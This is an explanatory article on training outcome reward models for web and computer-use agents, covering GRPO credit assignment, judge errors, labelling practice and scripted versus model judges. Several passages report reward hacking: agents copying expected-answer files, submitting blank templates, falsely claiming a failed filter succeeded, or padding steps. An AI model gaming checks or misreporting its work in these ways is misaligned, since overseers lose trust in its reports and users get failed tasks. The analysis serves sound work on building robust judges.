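# Outcome reward models for multi-step AI agents: training them, and keeping agents from exploiting them

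## What an outcome reward model does in agent training

An outcome reward model is a machine-learning model that reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and judges whether the agent accomplished it. Developers use that judgement as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The agents are language models, often able to read screenshots, that operate a web browser, a phone or a set of software tools for a user. A few lines of code can check whether an agent added up a column of figures correctly, but there is usually no such code for checking whether it found a quiet restaurant and booked a table for Friday, so a person or another model has to look at what the agent did and decide.

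### The loop and its record

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a new observation showing what the action changed. The model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing the next action. For example, *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained web agents on live websites. Its policy receives a screenshot, the page address, the open tabs and a short text about the effect of its last action. It outputs some reasoning and a call to one or more of 13 browser tools, such as click, write and scroll. Calling the "done" tool submits the final answer and ends the attempt. The attempt also ends if the browser fails or the agent reaches its step limit, which was 15 in the first stage of training and 30 in the second.

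A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\tau = (s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, \ldots, a_T, s_T)$, where each $s$ is a screenshot and each $a$ an action. The length $T$ ranges from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for a workflow with several stages. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives 10 to 100 or more turns as the usual range, with 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per trajectory.

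All of that typically earns one reward, at the end. The main reason is that success depends on where the attempt finishes. An open product page at step 9 is compatible with a correct purchase and with a botched one. It is possible to score the intermediate steps anyway, but the scores are expensive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RRO*, use a common recipe: stop after step $t$, let the policy finish the task $m$ separate times from there, and average the outcomes,

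$$r_{\text{step}}(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{\text{outcome}}\big(\text{continuation } j \text{ from step } t\big).$$

Scoring one 30-step trajectory with five continuations per step takes about 150 extra partial runs. Doing this on a live shop is worse, because every continuation that gets through checkout places an order and the site can't be rewound to step 12. The formula also computes step scores by averaging outcome verdicts, so a mistake in the outcome judge causes errors in the step scores.

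### One pair of shoes, and four ways to judge it

Suppose the task is "buy one pair of running shoes, size 42, for under 80 dollars". The agent searches, filters the results, opens a product page, picks the size and puts a 62-dollar pair in the cart. At checkout it accepts an 8-dollar extended warranty. At step 24 it reaches an "order confirmed" page and reports that it has bought the shoes. The shoes are right and the total is under the limit, but the user didn't ask for the warranty.

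Rosset and colleagues would call this attempt a failure, even though 23 of its 24 steps were fine. They judge the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that users forgive small things, like rounding 5.95 dollars to 6, but not unrequested side effects, and they give an unwanted warranty as an example.

There are four common ways to produce a verdict on a run like this one:

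- A **scripted check** is a program that tests the final state or answer against a condition written in advance. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a modern version, in which agents practise on cloned websites and a validation program queries the site's database afterwards. For the shoes, it would look for an order containing one pair in size 42 at under 80 dollars. It would pass the warranty run unless its author had thought to require that the order contain nothing else.
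- A **prompted judge** is a general-purpose model that receives the task and the trajectory, along with instructions to rule on success. It has had no training for this particular job.
- An **outcome reward model** does the same job after training on trajectories that carry success labels. Its output is a yes or no, or a probability of success.
- A **process reward model** scores single steps. A good one would approve of the search and the size selection and mark down the click that added the warranty.

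The literature uses terms loosely. "Verifier" can mean any of these, and Rosset and colleagues' verifier returns both a process score and an outcome verdict. The two can disagree. For example, an unrequested side effect almost always results in a failing outcome verdict but only partly lowers the process score.

### How one verdict reaches every action

Many recent agent-training systems turn verdicts into updates with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, and the judge gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

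$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Older methods train a second large model to predict how well an attempt should go. Using the group average instead saves a lot of memory and computation.

For example, an agent might make eight attempts at the shoe task: two real successes, five plain failures (such as buying the wrong size or buying nothing), and the warranty run. The table shows the advantages when the judge rejects the warranty run and when it wrongly approves it.

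| Attempts | Advantage if the judge is right | Advantage if it approves the warranty run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 real successes | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 1 warranty run | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| 5 plain failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The single error flips the sign of the warranty run's advantage, so the run now gets as much reinforcement as the correct purchases. It also reduces the reinforcement for those purchases by about a quarter. If all the other attempts had failed, the effect would be larger, because a lone approved attempt in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. With a correct verdict, the policy would have learned nothing from that group, because all eight rewards would have been equal.

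Now for what happens inside the trajectory. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, spell out the update token by token. In a slightly shorter notation, attempt $i$ pushes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$A_i \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid h_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the $k$-th token that the policy produced in the attempt, $h_k$ is the task and everything that came before that token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives it. The thing to notice is that $A_i$ stands outside the sum. The same number multiplies every token, so the click on the warranty gets +1.29 and so does the search that found the shoes. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the dilemma of uniform credit assignment. It works in the other direction too. Zhang's example is a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed run, which receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after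 it.

Implementations differ in how much weight they give long trajectories. Yang and colleagues average over the tokens within each turn and then add up the turns. They don't divide by the number of turns, because that would weaken the signal from harder tasks. As a result, a wrong verdict on a 30-step run counts roughly three times as much as one on a 10-step run.

Surprisingly, this works. Yang and colleagues started with a small model that had already been trained to imitate a few hundred demonstrations, and GRPO with uniform credit raised its average success rate on three web benchmarks from 52.0% to 68.4%. Averaging probably explains the improvement. A sensible search appears in both good and bad runs, but more often in good ones, and the difference accumulates over thousands of attempts.

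Giving some steps more credit than others, instead of crediting every step equally, helped modestly in experiments by Gandhi and colleagues. They had a judge score each run against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and cite the steps responsible for each ruling. They then shifted the advantage toward those steps. On the standard test split of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps, this raised success from 82.1% to 85.3% when the rubric adapted to the policy's attempts. With a fixed rubric, the gain was under one point, and success on the harder split fell by about one point.

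But averaging only removes errors that are unrelated to what the agent did. If the judge approves the warranty run every time, more attempts won't correct the error, and the policy will learn that accepting the warranty is fine.

### Wrong verdicts, and policies that learn to get them

A judge can be wrong in two ways. A **false positive** is a failed trajectory that the judge calls a success, like the warranty run in the right-hand column of the table. A **false negative** is a successful trajectory that the judge calls a failure. The false-positive rate is the share of failed trajectories that the judge calls successes, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful trajectories that it calls failures.

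A judge's **precision** is the share of approved runs that are good, which differs from both of these rates. Say a policy makes 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed, and the judge approves 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures. The false-positive rate is only 10% (8 of 80 failures), but the precision is 67% (16 of 24 approved runs), so a third of the trajectories that the algorithm reinforces are failures. This matters most early in training, when successes are rare. Rosset and colleagues report false-positive rates ranging from near zero to 45% or more, depending on the judge.

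The score that the judge gives is the **proxy reward**, and the score that a faultless judge would give is the **true reward**. Training uses the proxy because the true reward is too hard to get. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to human preferences being expensive, noisy and hard to observe. For example, Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 trajectories while training their main model, and few teams could have a person study each one before the next update.

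**Reward exploitation**, or reward hacking, occurs when the policy learns behaviour that raises the proxy reward without doing the task. A single false positive isn't yet exploitation. The policy can, however, learn to trigger **systematic error**, meaning error that depends on features of the trajectory. For example, a judge that puts too much weight on the last screenshot approves any trajectory that ends on an "order confirmed" page. Training against this judge reinforces reaching that page quickly, but not checking what is in the cart. The policy can learn this shortcut without any information that a judge exists, as long as it happens to take the shortcut often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it.

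Definitions of reward hacking also vary. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which studies coding tasks, counts a single solution as a hack if its proxy score is above one threshold and its true score is below another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which applies to whole policies. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, an imperfect proxy can meet this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that it gives every behaviour the same score. A judge that gives every run the same score is useless for training, so any imperfect judge worth using is exploitable in principle. The theorem doesn't settle how far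 a particular policy will exploit the judge in practice, which is an empirical question.

### From word problems to web browsers

Trained outcome judges predate web agents. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems and labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a verifier on those labels, then used it to pick the best of 100 new solutions to each test problem. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from making the model 30 times larger.

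Both of the problems above already appeared in Cobbe and colleagues' work. Some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so they entered the training data as false positives. Accuracy improved with more candidates only up to about 400 and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the search finding solutions that fool the verifier. No policy was being trained against the verifier, so selecting from enough candidates was sufficient to cause the drop.

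*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome-supervised and process-supervised reward models and used both as rewards in reinforcement learning. The outcome labels came from the answer key. The process labels took more work because people had to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The results were nearly the same. With the outcome model, 12.7% of final answers were wrong and 3.4% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% with the process model. This is encouraging for outcome rewards, but the comparison relied on an answer key, which a shopping task on a live website doesn't have.

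For agents, the first substitute was a prompted judge. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used general-purpose models to judge attempts at web and phone tasks. The reward was 0 at every step before the last, and 1 or 0 at the last. Pan and colleagues compared the verdicts with human judgements on Android phones and, on the web, with the handwritten checks of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted sites. The better judges agreed with these references 74.4% to 92.9% of the time. In most of these experiments the judge was given the list of actions but only the final screenshot, which for the shoe task would be the "order confirmed" page. Pan and colleagues used the verdicts to tell an agent when to retry, and step-by-step scores to select attempts for a model to imitate. On iPhone tasks, the imitation raised successes from 8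 to 14 out of 52.

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) put such a judge inside a full reinforcement learning loop on Android. The judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro prompted with a few human-labelled examples, disagreed with human annotators only 2.8% of the time on average. The policy, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, had a success rate of 17.7% after imitating human demonstrations and 67.2% after reinforcement learning. A separately trained model estimated which steps had improved the chances of success, so that steps were not all credited equally. Later that year, WebRL replaced the prompted judge with a trained one, which *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes as an answer to the scarcity of feedback on changing websites.

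Some agents are still trained with scripted checks. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained web agents entirely on rule-based binary success rewards. But whether a pipeline uses scripted checks or a model as judge is fairly closely tied to the kind of website it trains on. Yang and colleagues list 13 training pipelines for web agents, including their own. Those that pair scripted checks with a live environment all use simulated or self-hosted sites, where the developers control the database. The three that train on the open web all use a model to judge success.

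## Defining success and choosing what judges it

Most instructions to agents don't fully define success. "Buy one pair of running shoes, size 42, for under 80 dollars" leaves open whether shipping counts toward the 80 dollars and what the agent should do if the shoes are sold out. Developers have to decide these questions before they label any trajectories, because the policy will make thousands of attempts under whatever rule they pick.

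### What counts as doing the task

Rosset and colleagues give every trajectory two labels. The outcome label is a yes or no: would a reasonable user consider the task done? The process label is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked, given what the environment allowed. It comes from a rubric whose criteria are each worth a number of points:

$$P = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_n}{m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_n}.$$

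Here $n$ is the number of criteria that apply, $e_i$ is what the agent earned on criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is the most it could have earned. For example, "report the price of a window seat" applies only if there is a flight on the requested dates. If there isn't, the criterion is left out of both sums, so the agent isn't penalized. Rosset and colleagues count a score of 0.8 or more as a success when they need a yes-or-no result.

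The run that bought the right shoes and accepted an 8-dollar warranty would earn all 10 points on a rubric that gives 3 for finding a suitable pair, 3 for putting it in the cart and 4 for completing the order. Nobody can list in advance every unwanted thing an agent might do, so Rosset and colleagues search for side effects afterwards and penalise them by severity. If the warranty adds a 2-point criterion on which the agent earns nothing, the process score is 10/12, or 0.83, which is a success. If it adds a 3-point criterion, the score is 10/13, or 0.77, which is a failure. The outcome label is failure in both cases.

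Applied to other versions of the shoe task, their rules give these labels:

| What the agent did | Process | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought the right pair and nothing else | Success | Success |
| Bought the right pair and a warranty | Reduced score | Failure |
| Found size 42 sold out, reported it and stopped | Success | Failure |
| Found size 42 sold out, then bought a matching pair elsewhere | Success | Success |
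| Bought size 41 | Failure | Failure |
| Reported an order that it never placed | Failure | Failure |
| Asked for a delivery address that the user had left out | Success | Success |

The two labels are meant to differ in the third row. Sold-out stock, login walls and CAPTCHAs (tests that keep bots out) are outside the agent's control, so they don't reduce the process score, but the outcome is still a failure because the user didn't get the shoes. This happens often enough to matter. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' judge gave an agent running on GPT-5 a success rate of 63.5% by process and 39.9% by outcome.

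Both labels have problems as a training reward. With the outcome label, a run blocked by a CAPTCHA scores zero even if the agent acted sensibly. GRPO partly corrects for this, because an obstacle that stops every attempt in a group has no effect on the policy. An obstacle that stops only some attempts does more harm, because GRPO then penalises sensible actions in the blocked ones. The process label avoids this, but it would reward the policy for reporting obstacles, and reporting that shoes are sold out is much easier than buying them. Rosset and colleagues count giving up after one failed attempt as an avoidable mistake, but this only helps if the judge can detect it. It is probably safer to reward the outcome and use the process label to discard attempts that the environment blocked.

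Ambiguous instructions are harder, because users differ in what they would accept. For example, someone who asks for a table through resy.com may or may not accept a booking through opentable.com. Rosset and colleagues assume that the user mainly wants a table and is flexible about the platform unless the instruction says otherwise. An agent that guesses missing information fails if the guess doesn't match what the user wanted.

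Success criteria can also easily be too strict. Rosset and colleagues found that language models writing rubrics often add requirements the user never stated. In one task, the user asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. Removing these added criteria changed the run's score from 5 out of 9, which failed, to 5 out of 6, which passed.

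Even "buy" turns out to be ambiguous. Rosset and colleagues treat payment as a boundary that an agent shouldn't cross without permission, and an instruction to buy doesn't necessarily give it. For a task that ended with buying a face wash on Amazon, their rubric asked the agent to proceed up to that boundary and no further. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which tests judges against expert labels, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent stopped with the cereal in the cart, and the run counted as a failure. That shop was a simulation in which no real money moves, which may explain the difference. But a team that merged the two datasets would be teaching its judge two meanings of "buy". (For the shoe task, assume that the user has allowed the agent to pay.)

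The two projects also treat side effects differently. Lù and colleagues record them separately from success, so the warranty run could count as a success with a side effect. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, it is a failure. Either convention can work, but a reward that uses only Lù and colleagues' success label will reinforce the side effect.

### Who labels, and how far they agree

For CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues' set of human labels, in-house experts labelled 140 trajectories. Annotators from an outside firm, Browserbase, labelled another 106, with two people on each. The Browserbase annotators practised on 10 trajectories with known answers, then judged each of the 106 in two stages. In the first, they saw the task, the rubric without scores, and what the agent did. In the second, they also saw the verdict and scores from the researchers' own judge, and said whether they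 agreed.

Seeing the judge's reasoning led the annotators to change 34 of their outcome labels (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator said they had at first given too much credit to work that looked mostly correct. For example, an agent reached the right page of New York's transit authority and extracted the names of some Brooklyn maps, but never gave the user the list. Another agent set every filter correctly in a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, but picked a car when the results showed a cheaper one.

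These examples suggest that many of the changes were real corrections, since the annotators could recheck the screenshots. But 33 of the 34 changes moved toward the judge's verdict, and some of that could be deference to the judge. Showing annotators deliberately wrong reasoning would help separate the two explanations. Until then, labels made with a judge's help are a slightly generous standard for measuring that judge.

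The annotators also disagreed with each other. In the first stage, pairs gave the same outcome label 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.57. After they saw the judge's reasoning, raw agreement rose to 82.5% but kappa fell to 0.53. Kappa probably fell because successes had become rarer, and two people who label nearly everything a failure will often agree by chance. On whether the process was a success, the pairs agreed only 72.8% of the time in both stages.

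For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues had six web-agent researchers label 1,302 trajectories from four agent models on five benchmarks. For each trajectory, the annotators recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They saw screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. They settled disagreements by discussion. To test consistency, a second annotator labelled one agent's runs on WebArena, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

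Even this careful procedure produced labels that another expert rejected. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team re-inspected 30 randomly sampled runs that AgentRewardBench lists as successes and found that 8 of them (27%) were failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. Rosset and colleagues call the 27% a false-positive rate, but in the terms used here it is a precision of 73%. The sample is small (the true share of bad labels could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%), and some of the gap may come from the two teams' different rules. Still, a model that fitted these labels perfectly would approve some failed runs.

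### When the script is wrong

Scripted checks make mistakes, although they are often treated as the ground truth for judges. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. They reviewed every run that the scripts had approved and found no false positives. Two researchers also reviewed the rejected runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both concluded that 34 of them had succeeded. Adding these runs raises the agent's success rate on the 361 tasks from the official 55.9% to about 65%, so the scripts had rejected roughly one in seven real successes.

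The causes were mundane. One task was to change the browser's language to Korean. The agent used shell commands, but the script accepted only changes made through the menus. Another was to name a photo after the mountain in it. The script rejected the agent's choice, "Mount Huashan.jpg", though it accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". A third was to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent used column D, but the script checked only column C.

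Errors like these are systematic, so a policy trained on the first script would learn to avoid the command line, even though no user asked for that.

Lù and colleagues found a larger problem in older benchmarks, whose official scripts rejected 44% of the runs that experts judged successful. In one case, the script required an exact match and rejected the correct answer, Acadia National Park, because the agent gave it in a full sentence. The scripts also ranked the agents wrongly. On WebArena, they gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts gave GPT-4o the higher rate (42.3% to 33.3%).

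Cui and colleagues found no cases of scripts approving failed runs, but in AgentRewardBench, experts judged 16% of the script-approved runs to be failures. The worst result comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training data. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had coding models write 603 checks for office tasks such as financial memos, and all of the checks gave full marks to the reference answers. The team then corrupted the most important number in each of 38 documents, and none of the documents received a failing grade. The score stayed at 1.0 for 25 of them. For the other 13, a check caught the error, but averaging it with the other items lowered the total by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

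So the quality of a script depends heavily on who wrote it and how they tested it. Confirming that it accepts a correct answer is a weak test. Cui and colleagues' clean result also covers only ordinary attempts, so it is weak evidence of how those scripts would hold up against a policy trained on them.

### Scripts, prompted judges and trained models

The choice between the three main sources of an outcome reward is mostly a choice between different weaknesses:

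| | Scripted check | Prompted judge | Trained outcome reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Tasks with a checkable end state | Almost any task | Tasks resembling its training data |
| Cost | High to write, almost nothing to run | Low to set up, high to run | High to train, moderate to run |
| Usual error | Rejects valid alternatives, misses what nobody thought to check | Credits work that it couldn't verify | Follows the errors in its labels |
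| Exploitation | Satisfying the condition without doing the task | Producing a convincing record | Producing whatever features the training data linked to success |

The main reason to use a model is that it can judge more kinds of tasks than a script can. A script can't judge whether a slide looks right, and it limits developers to tasks whose results they can specify in advance. However, Cui and colleagues point out that a model that reads the trajectory can miss important evidence, such as a changed file or a background process, because the screenshots may not show it. A script can check for these by querying the system directly.

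A judge can be expensive to run. On a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots, Rosset and colleagues' judge made 65 model calls, many of them in parallel. Judging all of Yang and colleagues' roughly 54,000 training trajectories this way would take about 3.5 million calls. This expense is the practical reason to train a smaller judge, even though training one requires labels and computation.

Prompted judges tend to overestimate success. Averaged over the five benchmarks in AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 31.3% according to experts, 35.3% according to a GPT-4o judge, and 16.3% according to the scripts. Shi and colleagues give a plausible reason for the overestimates. Their judge, which received only text, marked items about embedded charts as correct while stating that it couldn't verify them. A judge built to be strict can underestimate success instead; Rosset and colleagues'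 judge rejects about three in ten real successes.

Prompted judges can also be inconsistent. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three copies of the same work, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A script would have given all three the same score. GRPO turns such differences into positive and negative advantages for identical behaviour. This noise should average out, so it is less worrying than a systematic error.

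Agents can exploit weaknesses in every source. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures this in agents that use tools, describes it as a persistent failure. With scripts, the weakness is usually a condition that is easier to meet than the task. Shi and colleagues report that where checks were weak, agents could submit a blank template or the unedited original file and still score over 80%. In another case, an agent that had to write two financial risk reports opened the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word.

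When the judge is a model, the policy can influence the evidence. One agent in AgentRewardBench tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded, which the judge accepted. A script that checked for the filter wouldn't have read the agent's reasoning. This advantage of scripts is easy to overlook because they are rigid.

Comparisons of judges often leave out trained ones, so it is harder to say how well they do. Cui and colleagues tested eight ways of judging desktop runs, all using the same general-purpose model with different prompts, inputs and tools. They list training a dedicated judge as future work. In principle, a trained model should be as flexible as a prompted one and cheaper to run. It is also likely to learn its labellers' mistakes, including any tendency to approve work that looks mostly correct.

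Combining scripts with a model judge seems best where feasible. Shi and colleagues start with rubrics written by professionals, turn every item that a program can check reliably into a script, and leave the rest to a judge. They also recommend hard gates, conditions that fail the whole attempt if a central fact is wrong, whatever the other items score. For the shoe task, a script could confirm that the order contains one pair in size 42 and nothing else, and a model would only have to decide whether they are running shoes.

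### Rewards computed from a website's database

Developers who build the website themselves can compute rewards from its records. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* with 500 synthetic websites, covering areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Each has 15 to 30 pages, a database, and tasks with conditions that a program can test against the site's state. The policy sees only the rendered page.

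The final condition for task $t$ is $C_t$. The system also breaks it into intermediate conditions, such as having visited a required page or created the right record. $\Psi_t(s)$ is the weighted share of these that hold in state $s$. The reward for step $k$ is

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[C_t(s_{k+1}) = 1] + \alpha\big(\Psi_t(s_{k+1}) - \Psi_t(s_k)\big) - \gamma\,\epsilon_k - \eta.$$

The first term rewards finishing the task and the second rewards progress. $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the site rejected an invalid change to its records, and $\eta$ is a small penalty for every step. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

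Over a whole attempt, the differences in the second term add up to $\alpha(\Psi_t(s_{\text{end}}) - \Psi_t(s_{\text{start}}))$, so the policy can't collect reward by repeatedly doing and undoing the same action. For example, if putting the right shoes in the cart raises $\Psi_t$ from 0.4 to 0.6, taking them out lowers it to 0.4 again. The agent loses exactly what it gained, and the step penalty makes adding and removing the shoes a net loss.

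Adding the progress term to the rest of the reward raised the policy's success rate from 42.6% to 58.7% on synthetic sites it hadn't trained on. The policy had fewer than 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents built on language models.

The bigger lesson is that the tasks themselves may be impossible. When a language model generated the websites without further checks, an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. The others had broken links, missing buttons or conditions that no sequence of actions could satisfy. Even a perfectly accurate check would have returned "failure" for every attempt at these tasks, regardless of the policy. Automated verification and repair raised the feasible share to 94.8%, compared with 53.2% for simple rule-based checks.

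These rewards can still be wrong when the completion conditions omit a requirement. The warranty run, for example, would still get full reward if the condition didn't forbid extra items. A language model drafts the conditions along with the pages, and Shi and colleagues' corrupted documents show how much model-written checks can miss. The method also requires control of the database, so it can't be used to train agents on live shops.

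### Judging steps instead of outcomes

The progress term is a process reward, because it rewards steps along the way. Most tasks don't come with a list of checkable intermediate conditions, so the alternative is to train a model to score steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebArbiter* for doing this on web tasks, which are long and include irreversible actions, like submitting the wrong form. A verdict at the end comes too late to prevent a mistake or to help the agent choose between actions, and it doesn't identify the step that caused the mistake.

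The WebArbiter model reads the task, the current page, the history and two candidate actions. It works out criteria that suit the situation, compares the actions against them in writing and picks one. In the test, an agent proposed five actions at each step and WebArbiter chose among them in a knockout tournament. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, this raised the success rate from 23.5% to 40.5% for an agent using GPT-4o-mini and from 31.9% to 47.0% for one using GPT-4o. The scores without the tournament come from an earlier paper, so the exact gains are less certain. But when an untrained GPT-4o-mini chose the actions, the gain was only about one point, which suggests that most of the improvement came from training the step judge.

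This is good evidence that step scores help an agent choose actions, but not that they make a good training reward, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an open direction. The two uses differ greatly because the judge in their search scores five candidates from a fixed policy, whereas in training the policy adapts to whatever the judge scores highly.

The reply from the other side is that step scores usually come from a learned model too, and a policy can exploit it at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if a process reward model favours steps that look plausible over steps that are valid, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. One form of process reward that it gives is

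$$r_t = \log q_\psi(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ is the task, $z_t$ is step $t$ and $q_\psi$ is the model's estimated probability that the step is correct. A logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so if these rewards are simply added up, every extra step lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. That favours short attempts, whether or not they are good ones.

Averaging has the opposite problem. *ScalePRM* (2025), which trained models on written solutions, tried a reward that was 40% average step score and 60% final verdict. The number of steps rose steadily during training, because extra correct steps raise the average. For example, a five-step solution with one bad step averages 0.8. Adding 15 trivial but correct steps raises the average to 0.95 and the reward by 0.06, with no improvement in the answer. Under GRPO, even this small bonus can dominate. If eight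 attempts all fail and differ only in that one is padded, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone success would. A web agent could pad its record by scrolling or reopening the cart. Another scheme in *ScalePRM*, which had no penalty tied to the number of steps, collapsed into single-step solutions.

None of this proves that outcome rewards are safer, because agents can exploit them too. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that process reward models have been studied much less than outcome models, and some of their weaknesses may be undiscovered. In mathematics, Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer error rates with outcome-based and process-based supervision, but correct reasoning steps required process-based feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. For long agent tasks, the strongest argument for step-level reward is the increase from 42.6% to 58.7% on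 the synthetic websites, but there a program checked progress against a database, without a learned model.

For tasks without such a database, there are two practical reasons to get the outcome judge right before the process judge. People agree less about process than about outcomes, as Rosset and colleagues' annotators did, so the labels for a process judge will be noisier. Cui and colleagues also argue that step-level rewards depend on outcome verdicts, because you have to know whether an attempt succeeded before you can look for the decisive steps in a success or the fatal error in a failure.

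## Training the reward model

Developers usually make an outcome reward model by training a general-purpose language model to predict the success labels on a set of trajectories. This is ordinary supervised learning, so most of the decisions are about which trajectories to use, where the labels come from, and how much of each trajectory to include in the model's input.

### The recipe from WebRL

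An early recipe, and still a typical one, comes from Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*. They trained agents on WebArena, whose existing tasks had scripted checks. But they also wanted the agents to practise on new tasks that GPT-4o wrote during training, and nobody had written scripts for those. Their solution was to use the old scripts to label training data for a model, which could then judge the new tasks:

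1. They took the training tasks of WebArena-Lite and made more of them by rewording instructions and swapping details such as place and product names. They adjusted the scripts to match.
2. Several policies attempted these tasks, including WebRL's own agents and those of the competing methods. The scripts labelled the resulting 12,200 trajectories.
3. Each training example contained the instruction, the list of past actions and the HTML code of the final page. Qi and colleagues left out the earlier pages because HTML is long and language models can read only so much at once.
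4. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer YES or NO to whether the trajectory completed the task, going through the data four times.
5. During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if the model gave YES a higher probability than NO, and 0 otherwise.

They then compared the model with three prompted judges based on GPT-4:

| Judge | Accuracy on test tasks (labels from scripts) | Accuracy on 100 trajectories (labels from people) |
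| --- | --- | --- |
| WebRL's reward model | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, same input | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 with a captioning model | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V, which reads images | 71.2% | 70.5% |

The right-hand column is more informative because it uses human labels. The reward model was trained on labels from scripts, so it may have learned their quirks, which would raise its score on test tasks labelled by similar scripts. It did almost as well against human labels, so most of its advantage probably doesn't come from those quirks. However, with 100 trajectories, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and the GPT-4 models of 2024 are far behind current ones. The result is good evidence that training can make a small model competitive with a much larger prompted one, but the size of the gap is out of date.

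An accuracy of 80% also means that one verdict in five was wrong, and Qi and colleagues don't break the errors down into false positives and false negatives. Reinforcement learning with this reward still raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on WebArena-Lite to 42.4%, from 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations.

### The loss and the threshold

Let $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$ be the log-probabilities that the model gives to YES and NO. Ignoring all other words, the probability of YES is

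$$p = \frac{\exp(\ell_Y)}{\exp(\ell_Y) + \exp(\ell_N)}.$$

With labels $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), the cross-entropy loss over $N$ trajectories is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

Training code usually applies the loss to the model's whole vocabulary, but the difference is negligible once the model puts nearly all its probability on the two words. For a successful trajectory, the loss is 0.11 at $p = 0.9$ and 2.30 at $p = 0.1$, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

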